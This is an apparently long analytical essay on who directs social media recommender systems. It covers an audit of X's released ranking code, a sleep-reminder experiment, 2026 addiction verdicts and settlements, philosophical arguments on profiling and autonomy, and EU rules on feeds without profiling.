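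A single post can pass through all of these. Bekavac and Mayer traced how a paying subscriber's reply is scored for someone who doesn't follow the author. The 48-hour rule is public. A ranking model that isn't in the release then predicts fifteen kinds of engagement, and the code adds up the predictions using weights that X kept elsewhere. Two more rules each multiply the score by 0.75, one because the reader doesn't follow the author and the other because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the score. Both multipliers are defaults that X can override on the live service.

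X had left old code from 2023 in the repository, including 36 references to settings that no longer existed there. Without the check for a working path, Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these leftovers from an incomplete update as secrets.

They found 13 components that the running code needed and the release lacked:

- two ranking models, called Navi and Phoenix
- the service that scores how well a post matches a user's interests
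- the settings and data behind each account's reputation score
- the system that produces Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes for Grok's topics
- the table of "evergreen" posts and the index of "evergreen" videos
- the source of three kinds of verification badge
- the product that supplies a row of videos in the feed
- the values of the 30 weights
- the switches that determine whether Grok's labels, Phoenix and some other parts run at all

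In judging who sets the goals, the level at which information is missing matters more than how much is missing overall. The weights and switches are human decisions that X kept private. The ranking models contain learned judgements that nobody at X wrote down and that staff might not be able to explain. An outside auditor can't easily tell a choice that X's managers hid from one that no manager made. X has since published the weights of its new system, which settles the question for that level only.

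### From a written rule to a learned one

The repository's history also contains a clear example of a business aim turned into a number, though X later reversed the decision. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy with a subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. If the model gave equal scores to posts by two people Ana didn't follow, and only one of them had paid for a checkmark, the code doubled that person's score.

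By 2025, those multipliers had been removed or were inactive, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the ranking model still received the author's checkmark as an input. The model might have learned to favour subscribers, mark them down or ignore their status, and the code doesn't show which. Removing the multiplier meant that the treatment of subscribers depended at least partly on training rather than on a value in the settings file.

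Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, thinks the same has happened with politics. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment the institute published after the January release, he argues that Elon Musk no longer has to tell programmers to build his views into the feed, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform, and populist and right-wing accounts are good at provoking it.

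This is plausible, but Wiedemann reports no test of the new model, and the trial that found a conservative slant on X tested the old one. If the slant comes from training on users' reactions, Musk may also be getting a result he likes without directing it, and an owner with the opposite politics might get the same result from the same model. The two owners would differ in whether they tried to correct it.

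### Judgements left to language models

Language models have taken over a different kind of decision, which is judging the content of posts. When X's 2025 system has its Grok layer switched on, it attaches 13 pieces of information to every post under consideration. These include whether Grok classes the post as spam, violent or "low quality", a score for "slop", and whether the post leans politically left or right. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

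Bekavac and Mayer point out that the release nowhere defines "slop" or "spam". The code receives a verdict and acts on it. Staff at X still decide that spam should be removed, but Grok determines what counts as spam, and its instructions are not public. Suppose Ana's cousin posts the same cake three times with a link to her bakery. Whether she is spamming or just proud of her baking depends on what the rule means, and no one at X ever has to consider that question.

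Automated classifiers did similar work before Grok, but outsiders could at least see how X had built those in the 2023 system. A language model may also produce a different label if an auditor submits the same post again. X stores each label Grok produces, which keeps the treatment of a post consistent, but the stored label doesn't explain why the post is treated that way.

The political label shows how easy it is to read too much into code. According to a comment beside it, the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it showed each user. That recording, like the whole Grok layer, is off by default in the published code, and the audit can't establish what X has turned on.

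Other companies are moving the same way. On an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertisements. (LLMs are large language models.)

Companies have delegated less to software in setting the weights. LinkedIn's notification policy learns how to balance several rewards, but staff chose the rewards. X's August code includes an option, off by default, that lets software choose which little-seen post to try out next by sampling from its estimates of how many likes each would get. The 2025 code could also vary the weights at random for each user each day. Engineers could use this variation to find which weights produce the most of the outcome they measure, and could let software adopt those weights automatically.

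An AI agent that wrote ranking code, proposed weights and ran the tests would go a step further by doing the engineers' own job. Much would still depend on who chose the measure of success. If managers told the agent to increase the number of days people use the app, they would have set the goal and left the agent to find ways to reach it, though they might know very little about what it had found. The agent would set the goal only if it could replace that measure, and none of the feeds or notification policies described so far does that.

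### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

People can choose a goal and still fail to achieve it. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* tested a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a large video platform. Celebrities recorded short videos encouraging people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random group of users, which made the videos more likely to appear but didn't guarantee that they would.

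Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

The paper's explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it got hardly any data to correct the mistake. The paper calls this an "inaction zone", where there is too little evidence to justify changing the recommendations.

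Suppose the system estimates that Ana would finish 20% of celebrity videos, when she would really finish half. It shows her two in a month and she finishes one. If the 20% were right, she would still have a 36% chance of finishing at least one, so the system keeps its estimate. Then the campaign shows her 20 reminders and she finishes ten. If the 20% were right, the chance of her finishing at least ten would be about 1 in 400. The system raises its estimate and continues to show her celebrity videos after the reminders have stopped.

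Habit and the recommender's learning probably both contributed to the persistence. In the experiment that paid people to use their phones less, part of the reduction lasted after the payments ended, and a week of staying up later might have a similar effect in the other direction. The paper argues for the recommender's learning because the mix of videos in people's feeds also changed, and because the effects varied with how much of this content people had seen before.

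The managers had full control over the boost but not over what the recommender would learn from people's reactions, because its objective was still to find videos that people would watch. The recommender treated a reminder to sleep as another video with a famous person in it. This is good evidence that managers' control is incomplete. However, the system kept its existing objective, which the campaign helped it pursue, and didn't resist the managers or adopt a goal of its own.

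The paper also suggests that platforms could run campaigns like this to discover tastes that their recommenders have missed. Managers who did so would be deliberately producing the effect that surprised the managers in this case.

### What the courts have decided

American courts have faced the related question of whether companies are responsible for how the design of their products affects people. In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or by her initials, KGM, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media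 addiction* (2026).

Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. They chose this focus because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post, so a claim about the videos themselves would probably have failed. Both companies argued throughout the five-week trial that the case still came too close to that protection. YouTube also argued that it is a video service and not social media.

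Zuckerberg's testimony did not help Meta. Jurors didn't find him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, attributed this to catching a well-prepared executive off guard.

The verdict is strong evidence that a jury will hold companies responsible for design, but weaker evidence about who directs the systems. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a jury could blame Meta for leaving a recommender alone as well as for steering it, just as a factory owner can be negligent about an unattended machine. Human control is clearer for autoplay than for ranking, because people at the company chose to include autoplay and could quickly turn it off for everyone.

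Mike Masnick, who has criticised Meta for years, attacked the verdict the next day in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he argues, so the harm must come from the content. He adds that calling the presentation of content "design" leaves Section 230 protecting almost nothing, because even a small forum has to put its posts in some order.

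Masnick's example shows only that autoplay does no harm without videos people want to watch. The videos might also do much less harm without autoplay. When researchers reordered Reddit posts and search results without changing the content, people chose differently, so design can have its own effect even if it always needs content to work on. Masnick's worry about small websites is more persuasive, because a jury has no obvious way to tell a harmful ordering of content from an ordinary one.

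He also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who calls the way a service configures its feed "publishers' editorial decisions". Goldman is arguing against liability, but he still attributes the decisions to the publisher. Kaley's lawyers and their critics disagree about whether the law should punish these choices, but neither side thinks the software made them.

The verdict is not final, because Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July, leaving their detailed arguments for later. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had refused in June to order a new trial, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies also failed to have the verdict overturned.

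Trials since then have ended before anyone could rule on the facts. In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, the first of 29 to try their consumer protection claims. Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the eight jurors only advised and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. The court also planned to hear all 29 states' claims that Meta had illegally collected children's data.

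Instagram head Adam Mosseri, testifying in a trial between Meta and a group of states, objected to a state lawyer's emphasis on how few young people used a feature that encourages them to take breaks, according to Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Offering such a feature is a human decision, and so is leaving it unchanged after learning that hardly anyone uses it, though low use alone doesn't show that executives wanted it to fail.

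The court never resolved the point, because Meta's settlement with 47 states on 26 August ended the trial. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles test case, with two plaintiffs, was due to start in November. Meta settled before the trial, and Snap settled on 2 November, during jury selection. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and TikTok had also settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The March verdict therefore remains the only one from the Los Angeles test cases.

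### Who put the post there?

One common view is that the phrase "the algorithm" hides the people involved. When a company says that its algorithm promoted something, it leaves out the staff who set the weights and the executives who wanted more replies. Zuboff made much the same complaint about Google's remark that search engines retain data. Another common view is that looking for a responsible person is naive, because nobody at X decided to show Ana the post about nurses and nobody could have predicted that she would see it.

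The second reading is right that no person chose the single placement, but that alone doesn't put the system in charge. A lottery company uses a machine to draw the winning numbers, and it still runs the lottery because it sets the price, the prizes and the odds.

One difference between a feed and a lottery supports the second reading. The lottery company knows the odds in advance, but X's staff can set the weight for replies to 5 without knowing whether this will mostly promote friendly questions, jokes or insults. The result depends on what Phoenix has learned and on how millions of people behave. Facebook's managers found out only later that the quantity they had chosen favoured anger, and the video platform's managers found out in the same way that theirs favoured celebrities.

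Responsibility may also be divided among several people. One person might have set the weight, another chosen the training data and a third decided to leave a filter off, each for sensible reasons. If Ana asked who had put the post in her feed, all three could truthfully say that they hadn't. The company is still responsible, because it employs all three and can change what any of them did.

On balance, the first reading fits the evidence better for goals and weights, and the second for predictions and placements. The hardest cases are those where people chose a goal and the system reached it in a way they hadn't foreseen. The managers who approved the sleep reminders didn't intend to keep anybody up, so it would be unfair to say they directed that result. But if they ran the same campaign again after seeing the figures, the extra hours would be their decision.

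## Does profiling undermine users' autonomy?

Nobody forced the people who saw the sleep reminders to keep watching, so perhaps the lost sleep was their own decision. Whether it was depends on what counts as *autonomy*, which broadly means governing one's conduct by reasons and values one can endorse as one's own. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, so they can reach different conclusions about whether the same person's viewing that evening was autonomous.

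Suppose Ana has an early shift tomorrow. She opens a video app at 10 p.m., meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at 11:10. Nobody lied to her, and she could have closed the app at any time.

### Three accounts of the same hour

On one account, people act autonomously when they endorse what they do on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. Ana wants to see the next video, but she may also wish that she didn't want to. By this standard, she spent the hour autonomously if she decides the next morning that she needed the rest, but not if she wishes she had been able to stop, however much she enjoyed each video. Many people seem to have that wish at least sometimes, since most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set themselves time limits and kept them.

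This account has trouble with a feed that changes what people endorse. After a year on the app, Ana may have come to see an hour of videos as the normal end to a day. John Christman and others therefore add a condition about how a person acquired the desire, and illegitimate interference can violate that condition. But outside influences shape all tastes. Ana may like cooking because her grandmother did, and the condition helps only if we can explain why a grandmother's influence is legitimate and a feed's isn't.

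On a different account, autonomy depends on *responsiveness to reasons*, meaning whether Ana would have stopped if she had had a good reason to. If a call from her ward at half past ten would have got her up at once, but the thought of her alarm made no difference, then she was responding to some reasons and not to others, and her autonomy was reduced rather than lost. If she had thought about the alarm and decided that the videos were worth it, she would have been acting autonomously, even if she regretted it later. This account is probably the easiest to test, because an app could remind a random group of users about their alarms and record how many left.

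On the *relational* account, Ana's autonomy depends on more than her state of mind. People develop and use the capacity to govern themselves through their relationships with others, so those relationships have to support it. Her autonomy therefore depends on whether she could leave the app without losing touch with her friends, and whether anyone would have to answer her if she objected to what it showed her. She could lack autonomy even on an evening when she stopped at ten past ten. One objection is that the account may contradict a contented user's view of her own life. But unlike the other two accounts, it distinguishes a user who can easily switch to another app from one who can't.

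### Hypernudges

The best-known argument that profiling undermines autonomy is in Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2017). A *nudge*, in the sense popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a way of arranging choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a canteen nudges its customers when it puts the salad in front of the lasagne. Yeung also counts speed humps as nudges, since drivers who don't mind the jolt can ignore them.

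A *hypernudge* keeps rearranging the choices in response to data. If a driver ignores a turn that Google Maps suggests, the software works out a new route from the car's new position, using live traffic data as well. Yeung thinks that search results and feeds work in a similar way, and steer users where the company wants them to go. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People decide autonomously when they are competent and informed, deliberate for themselves, and can justify the result by reasons they endorse.
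2. Many nudges work by getting around this deliberation and exploiting predictable lapses in it.
3. Hypernudges do so continuously, using each person's own data, and can reach millions of people at once.
4. Users have not given valid consent to this.
5. Hypernudges therefore fail to respect users' autonomy.

Much of Yeung's paper is about the limits of consent. By one estimate, a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they accept. Companies also find new uses for data after people have agreed to its collection. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people. It relied on its terms of service as consent, although nobody could have expected such an experiment when signing up. Agreeing to data collection also doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived. A canteen could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthier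 food more prominently because many customers want to eat well and find it difficult. The sign might make the nudge acceptable, but Yeung expects it would also make the nudge less effective.

That expectation may be wrong. *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) cites several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them. Personalised nudges also needn't be sinister. In one American study, an automated messaging system and a short script were enough to send school students different text messages depending on how far they had got with an application for college funding.

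A more serious objection comes from Yeung's own example. Google Maps repeatedly redirects the driver using her data and everybody else's, but she chose the destination. The rerouting helps her get where she has reasons to go. Software can therefore steer someone continuously and personally without reducing her autonomy, if it steers her towards her own goal. Ana didn't choose watch time as her goal that evening, so the objection doesn't show that the video app leaves her autonomy intact.

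Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback, and argues that it differs from other nudges mainly in how hard it is to avoid. A speed hump stays in one place, but a hypernudge keeps acting on people until they give in or leave altogether, and they lose much more by leaving Facebook or TikTok than by switching off a map. Understanding a system that keeps changing also takes effort, so many people will find it easier to go along with it.

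This is a better argument than the original because it doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly. Ana may be sensible to decide that resisting isn't worth the trouble. The argument also fits the relational account better than the reasons account that Yeung starts from. Yeung herself moves towards the relational account, since she thinks liberal theory is of little use for assessing a feed designed to keep people logged in if the company discloses this and users agree.

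### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum made a narrower argument in *Online Manipulation* (2019), which treats manipulation as hidden influence:

1. To manipulate people is to influence their decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.
2. Platforms collect data that can reveal such weaknesses, and can act on it through interfaces that users hardly notice.
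3. People whom a platform influences in this way act for reasons that aren't really their own.
4. Online manipulation therefore undermines autonomy.

This definition usefully excludes Google Maps and honest persuasion. It also fits the finding that hardly anyone in the Reddit experiment thought a post's position affected their choice. But hidden influence isn't enough by itself, because every list needs some order, and starting at the top is not obviously a weakness. There is also little evidence that platforms have found people's individual weaknesses, at least in politics, where the largest trial found that personal data made a conversation only slightly more persuasive.

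The best objection is that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, describe it as undermining people's power to make choices that advance their own goals, for example by preying on their emotions or passing whims. Many such weaknesses are just as strong when people know about them. If secrecy took away Ana's autonomy, disclosure should restore it. But she already knows that the next video will start by itself and that the company wants her to stay. X has published its scoring weights, and reading them wouldn't give anyone more willpower.

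Susser and colleagues could reply that Ana understands this in general but doesn't notice it happening. Mills similarly observes that people stop noticing technology once they are absorbed in what they are using it for. That is true of the hour on the video app, but also of a good thriller, whose author knows how to keep a reader up late. Whether a weakness is being exploited seems to matter more than whether the reader or viewer notices.

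### Power over a whole population

The philosophers Benn and Lazar use the term "Automated Influence" for the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. They examine the common complaints that this invades privacy, exploits users and manipulates them. They find that each complaint is weaker than it looks when a single user makes it, but stronger when it concerns the structure of society.

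On privacy, they argue that the record of Ana's viewing is about both her and the app, which helped produce it, so she has no automatic right to sole control over it. Refusing to share it might achieve little anyway, because a model may need data from as few as one person in five to make predictions about the rest. It can then apply what it has learned to the few details Ana can't avoid revealing.

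The complaint that companies exploit users has a similar problem, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. Benn and Lazar compare users to people who each own one piece of a valuable jigsaw, with many copies of every piece. A collector can buy a full set cheaply but still has to pay for the work of assembling it. But users' combined data is extremely valuable, and the companies decide almost alone what to do with it.

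Their argument about manipulation is the most relevant to autonomy:

1. Targeted influence seldom changes what any one person does, and usually little is at stake when it does.
2. Across a population, these small chances add up to large effects.
3. A few companies control the means of producing such effects, and the people affected have no real say in how they use them.
4. Power of this kind needs to be legitimate, and individual consent can't make it so.
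5. Automated Influence is therefore objectionable even if it does little to each person's autonomy.

They call this "stochastic manipulation". Suppose a platform shows a message to 10 million people, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of staying at home on election day because of it. The platform can't tell whether the message will work on Ana, and it very probably won't. But the platform can expect to keep about 50,000 people at home, and an election can easily be decided by fewer votes than that. If people respond independently, the total will almost certainly be within 1,000 of 50,000.

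Benn and Lazar also think an attempt wrongs its target less when it is unlikely to work, because it shows less disrespect. But they accept that when an attempt does work, its target loses just as much autonomy. The first premise is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because 50,000 people in the example have a real complaint, even though nobody could identify them.

One objection is that newspapers and broadcasters have long had power over populations, and another is that rival campaigns using the same tools may cancel each other out. The second objection is stronger for advertisers than for the platform, because no rival can respond on the same feed when the platform changes what everybody sees. The comparison with newspapers is fair, but everyone can read what a newspaper has printed, whereas only the platform has a record of what it showed to whom.

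The argument also doesn't settle what happened to Ana. If an elected board took over the video app, that might solve much of the legitimacy problem, but she could still be watching at ten past eleven. John Danaher combines the two issues in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He warns that algorithmic governance could reduce people to "moral patients", beings to whom things are done, because they would be subject to it without controlling it. That doesn't seem to follow. Most people have no control over the railway timetable, but they still decide for their own reasons which train to catch.

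### An offer timed to a mood

A profile can also describe someone's state at one moment. Miotto Lopes and Chen (2021), in *Timed influence*, call this "real-time profiling" and imagine a social media company, MoodX, whose software predicts users' current moods and advertises products to match, and sales soar. Some real gambling apps can already do something similar by targeting people who seem to be at a sports event.

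Many people would call MoodX manipulative, but Miotto Lopes and Chen don't base their objection on lost autonomy, deception, harm or impaired judgement. They argue instead that:

1. MoodX has a plan, made without its users, in which their moods serve its own aims. They call this "psychological hijacking".
2. Treating people's minds as instruments puts the company above them, which needs some justification even if they benefit.
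3. The same data and methods can expose people's vulnerabilities or create new ones, and others could use them to spread hatred or encourage self-harm. These are "gateway wrongs".
4. Real-time profiling is therefore wrong unless someone can justify it.

This argument works even if Ana is delighted with what she buys and would have made the same decision in any mood. It would also cover at least some notification policies. LinkedIn's and Douyin's fit a user's habits into a plan the user had no part in making, even though they don't rely on moods.

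The hijacking account is too broad, because it also covers much of ordinary life. Ana might wait until her manager is in a good mood before asking for a day off, or a doctor might wait until a patient is calm before explaining a diagnosis. Miotto Lopes and Chen accept part of this, since their opening example is a television family who save their bad news for the hour after the mother's spa day, and she feels used when she finds out. But if tact also needs a justification, then saying that profiling needs one is a weak criticism. The doctor has a good justification, because calm helps the patient to think. A company that offers a loan when someone is panicking about rent is relying on panic making it harder to think, and here the reasons account explains the wrong better than the hijacking account does. The point about gateway wrongs is sounder, but it depends on how likely the further misuse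 is.

### Does acting on a profile bypass the person?

The claim that organisations act on profiles instead of addressing persons suggests that one can deal with people without generalising about them. Kohl, in *The Pixelated Person*, denies this. Someone who believes that young men drive recklessly knows that some of them don't, and an employer who prefers applicants with good grades will sometimes reject a better worker. People can't manage without such generalisations, and Kohl holds that they are legitimate if they rest on sound evidence and don't add to a historic disadvantage.

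Looking only at Ana's own past wouldn't avoid the problem. Her viewing record can be interpreted only by comparing it with other people's, and using it to predict her behaviour next week assumes she will stay the same. Generalising can also be beneficial. If employers choose by grades, applicants can see the rule, work for better grades, or argue that theirs are misleading. Applying the same rule to everybody is also a form of equal treatment.

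Kohl argues that data-driven personalisation loses much of this. One problem is that the software finds correlations without explaining them. A shop might learn that a certain pattern of posts goes with heavy spending and target those customers, without knowing that depression causes both. It can therefore profit from an illness without feeling that it has done anything wrong.

Personalisation can also make people conform to the patterns it finds in others' behaviour. The system offers options based on what similar people did, and a person who picks one of them confirms the pattern. Those who want to object may lack the information they need to challenge the result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison term that rested partly on a risk score, although neither the defendant nor the sentencing court could examine how the software had calculated it.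 An organisation can then attribute the decision to the data, even though people chose to use the score.

These criticisms are strongest for courts, banks and employers, which make decisions about people. Users have more influence over a feed. Ana can skip the knife videos, and Cen and colleagues found in an experiment that people change what they do when they know what an algorithm is learning from. But changing her behaviour is a poor substitute for making an argument, because it only gives the software more behaviour to learn from, and she can't explain why its profile of her is wrong.

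Whether acting on a profile bypasses a person's judgement depends on what happens after the software makes its selection. If the software uses Ana's record to pick a video about knife sharpening, and she watches because she wants a sharper knife, the profile determined which video she was offered, but she still judged whether it was worth watching. If an app uses her record to find when she is too tired to judge, it bypasses her judgement. An app could get the same result without a profile by automatically starting the next video for everyone at midnight.

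Kohl goes further, holding that predictive profiling is incompatible with free will. On her view, society has to presume that people are moral agents, even if this is a "necessary political fiction", and no accurate prediction can disprove this presumption. But an accurate prediction may not count against it anyway. Ana's colleagues can predict with near certainty that she won't steal from a patient, because she has good reasons not to and acts on them. An accurate prediction is evidence against autonomy only if the behaviour was predictable for some other reason, such as a compulsion.

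### What kind of agent is a recommender?

The phrase "rather than people" implies that profiling systems have taken over a role people used to have. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that a modern recommender is neither an ordinary tool nor a full agent, and rates an example on eight properties that researchers associate with agency. The example is a video recommender that a company has trained to increase watch time.

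| Property | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain results | High |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High |
| Flexibility | Adapts to the situation | Moderate to high |
| Learning | Changes with experience | Fairly high |
| Autonomy | Starts actions without a prompt | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
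| Embodiment | Has a body in an environment | Very low |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low |

("Autonomy" here only means acting without a prompt, so a system could rate highly on it without having any values to endorse.)

People recognise an agent mainly by its body, movement it starts itself, and coherent behaviour that visibly aims at something. A runner who meets a growling dog, for example, slows down or takes another path. A recommender gives almost none of these signs, so people don't become wary of it, even though its learning and flexibility can make it hard to deal with.

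Crook calls a system "adversarial" to someone if it behaves as though it were maximising a quantity that depends on that person acting against her *higher-order goals*, the ones she has chosen on reflection. It doesn't need to represent those goals or intend any harm. Crook then sets four conditions for saying that this mixture of properties helps to explain a harm. Applied to Ana's hour, they are:

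1. She suffers harm because she acted against her higher-order goals.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her doing so.
3. The harm would have been smaller if the system had been less capable.
4. The harm would also have been smaller if she had recognised the system as an agent.

The first condition holds if she had wanted to sleep and is exhausted at work the next day. The third is plausible, since she would probably have stopped watching a feed of random videos sooner, although the studies Crook cites mainly report associations between recommender use and excessive viewing. The second is harder to meet because watch time increases whether or not she regrets the evening, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows. The same recommender may therefore be adversarial to her on Tuesday and helpful on Saturday.

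Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious and says it needs more research. The existing evidence shows only that people react differently to a system when researchers describe it differently. There is also some reason for doubt, because people who know that a casino wants their money still lose more than they meant to.

If Crook is right, a system can work against a user's goals without any person intending it, which partly supports the phrase "rather than persons". But the very low rating for reflexivity counts against the stronger reading, because a recommender that can't reflect on its goal can't decide that watch time was the wrong thing to increase. Benn and Lazar add that Automated Influence isn't wholly automated, and that people can be involved to varying degrees at every stage, from collecting the data to targeting the message.

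### Agency between user and platform

Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, rejects the choice between system and person. Mbioh argues that European and British law treats agency as something individuals possess, and the platform as a tool they use. Mbioh prefers Karen Barad's idea of "intra-action", in which agency arises within a relationship instead of belonging to either side beforehand. Ana's urge to watch one more video would then come about through her history, the model, other people's data and the moment when the video appeared, rather than being a desire she brought to the app or one the app put into her.

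The argument relies heavily on accurate prediction. According to Mbioh, recommenders may be over 90% accurate at predicting what will keep people engaged, and when the gap between forecast and behaviour becomes negligible, the system is directing behaviour as well as predicting it. This doesn't follow, since a shop can correctly predict winter coat sales without causing them. High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. If someone likes only 3% of the videos she sees, a program that always predicts "no like" will be right 97% of the time.

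Mbioh also appeals to the *law of large numbers*, the principle that averages become more stable as the number of cases grows. But a stable average doesn't make any individual case more predictable. In 10,000 coin tosses, the share of heads will almost always be between 48% and 52%, even though nobody controls how the coins land. A platform may be able to predict precisely how many people will still be watching at eleven without knowing whether Ana will be one of them.

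Feedback loops like the one behind Ana's cooking videos give the relational view better support, since nobody can say how much of the result came from her and how much from the app. The view may also describe vulnerable users well. Mbioh's example is someone unsure whether to keep taking antidepressants, who could end up with either sound medical advice or videos about miracle supplements. Such a person may have no settled intention for the platform to respect or override, and what they watch helps form one.

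On this view, "rather than persons" is a mistake because it assumes that one of two separate candidates has replaced the other. But saying that agency lies between the two sides can hide how unequal they are. The company, unlike Ana, can change the weights for everyone at short notice. Even if we can't divide a joint effect into each side's contribution, we can still find out who could have prevented it.

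### Influence, autonomy and responsibility

Many arguments about feeds move from the finding that a system influenced someone to the conclusion that the person was no longer in control, and then to the conclusion that the person isn't to blame. These are different things. A feed *influences* Ana if she would have acted differently with another one. She *loses autonomy* if her conduct no longer follows from reasons or values that she can endorse. She *loses responsibility* if it is no longer fair to hold her to account for what she did. A few cases show that they can come apart:

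| Case | Influence? | Less autonomy? | Less responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder gets Ana to a dentist's appointment that she had forgotten | Yes | No | No |
| The feed keeps her up for an hour that she regrets, and she is late for work | Yes | Yes, on the endorsement account | Little, if any |
| A convincing but false post says her shift starts at nine, so she arrives at nine | Yes | Accounts differ | Yes |
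| She watches for an hour out of habit and regrets it, but would have done so with any feed | No | Yes, on the endorsement account | Little, if any |

The reminder changed what Ana did and helped her carry out her own plan, so influence need not reduce autonomy and can even increase it. The false post is harder to classify, because she responded sensibly to what looked like a good reason, but someone else's falsehood determined what she ended up doing. Whether or not the post reduced her autonomy, it would be unfair to blame her for arriving at nine if she had no cause to doubt it.

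In the second case, Ana's manager can still reasonably complain. Ana knew that she had an early shift and that she tends to lose track of time on the app, and she could have left her phone in the kitchen. The complaint would be much less fair if she were severely depressed or fourteen years old. Losing some autonomy doesn't by itself remove responsibility, and how much remains depends on what the person knew and could have done beforehand.

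Ana's responsibility doesn't reduce the company's either, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. She can be responsible for being late, and the company for designing a feed that it knew would keep tired people watching. The recommender can't be held responsible for anything, even if it is an agent in Crook's limited sense. The growling dog is also an agent in that sense, but if it bites the runner, people will blame whoever let it out.

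## Can users switch profiling off or steer it?

Ana might prefer to keep the app and change how it picks her videos. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, gives her some right to do so. She can find out roughly how a feed works and, on the largest platforms, switch to one that doesn't use her profile.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the criteria that matter most, but they don't have to publish scoring weights, although X has done so. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling.

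*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, argues that Article 38 also covers advertisements, since recommender systems select those too. If so, Ana should be able to stop a very large platform from using her profile to show her whetstones. Under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, Meta committed to letting EU users choose between fully personalised and less personalised advertisements from January 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads under DMA*. The less personalised advertisements still use some of their data, but less of it.

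### Finding the switch

Platforms began offering feeds without profiling in the summer of 2023. Some added a chronological feed, while TikTok gave its European users an unpersonalised version of its feed. Gutelle (2023) welcomed this as a way for some users to think for themselves.

To get YouTube recommendations without profiling, people have to switch off YouTube History and lose the list of videos they have watched, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights organisation EDRi sent to the Belgian regulator in March. If Ana wanted YouTube to stop using the knife video to choose others, she would also lose the easiest way of finding it again. The setup screens for new accounts don't mention that a feed without profiling exists, though they do warn that switching off History will affect recommendations in other Google products. This is one side's case,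 but a regulator can easily check the screens it describes.

Article 27(3) requires the control for choosing between feeds to be "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the posts appear. In April 2025, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other groups complained that Meta made its feed without profiling hard to find and prevented people from setting it as their default. One of the four, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, took Meta to court that September.

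*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch court case about the option to switch off the profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram. Both platforms brought the profiled feed back whenever users reopened the app, and sometimes when they only moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices and make the option easier to reach. The judges held that making people choose again and again causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta had said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in about three for most users, but some 4% didn't get them until at least mid-March 2026.

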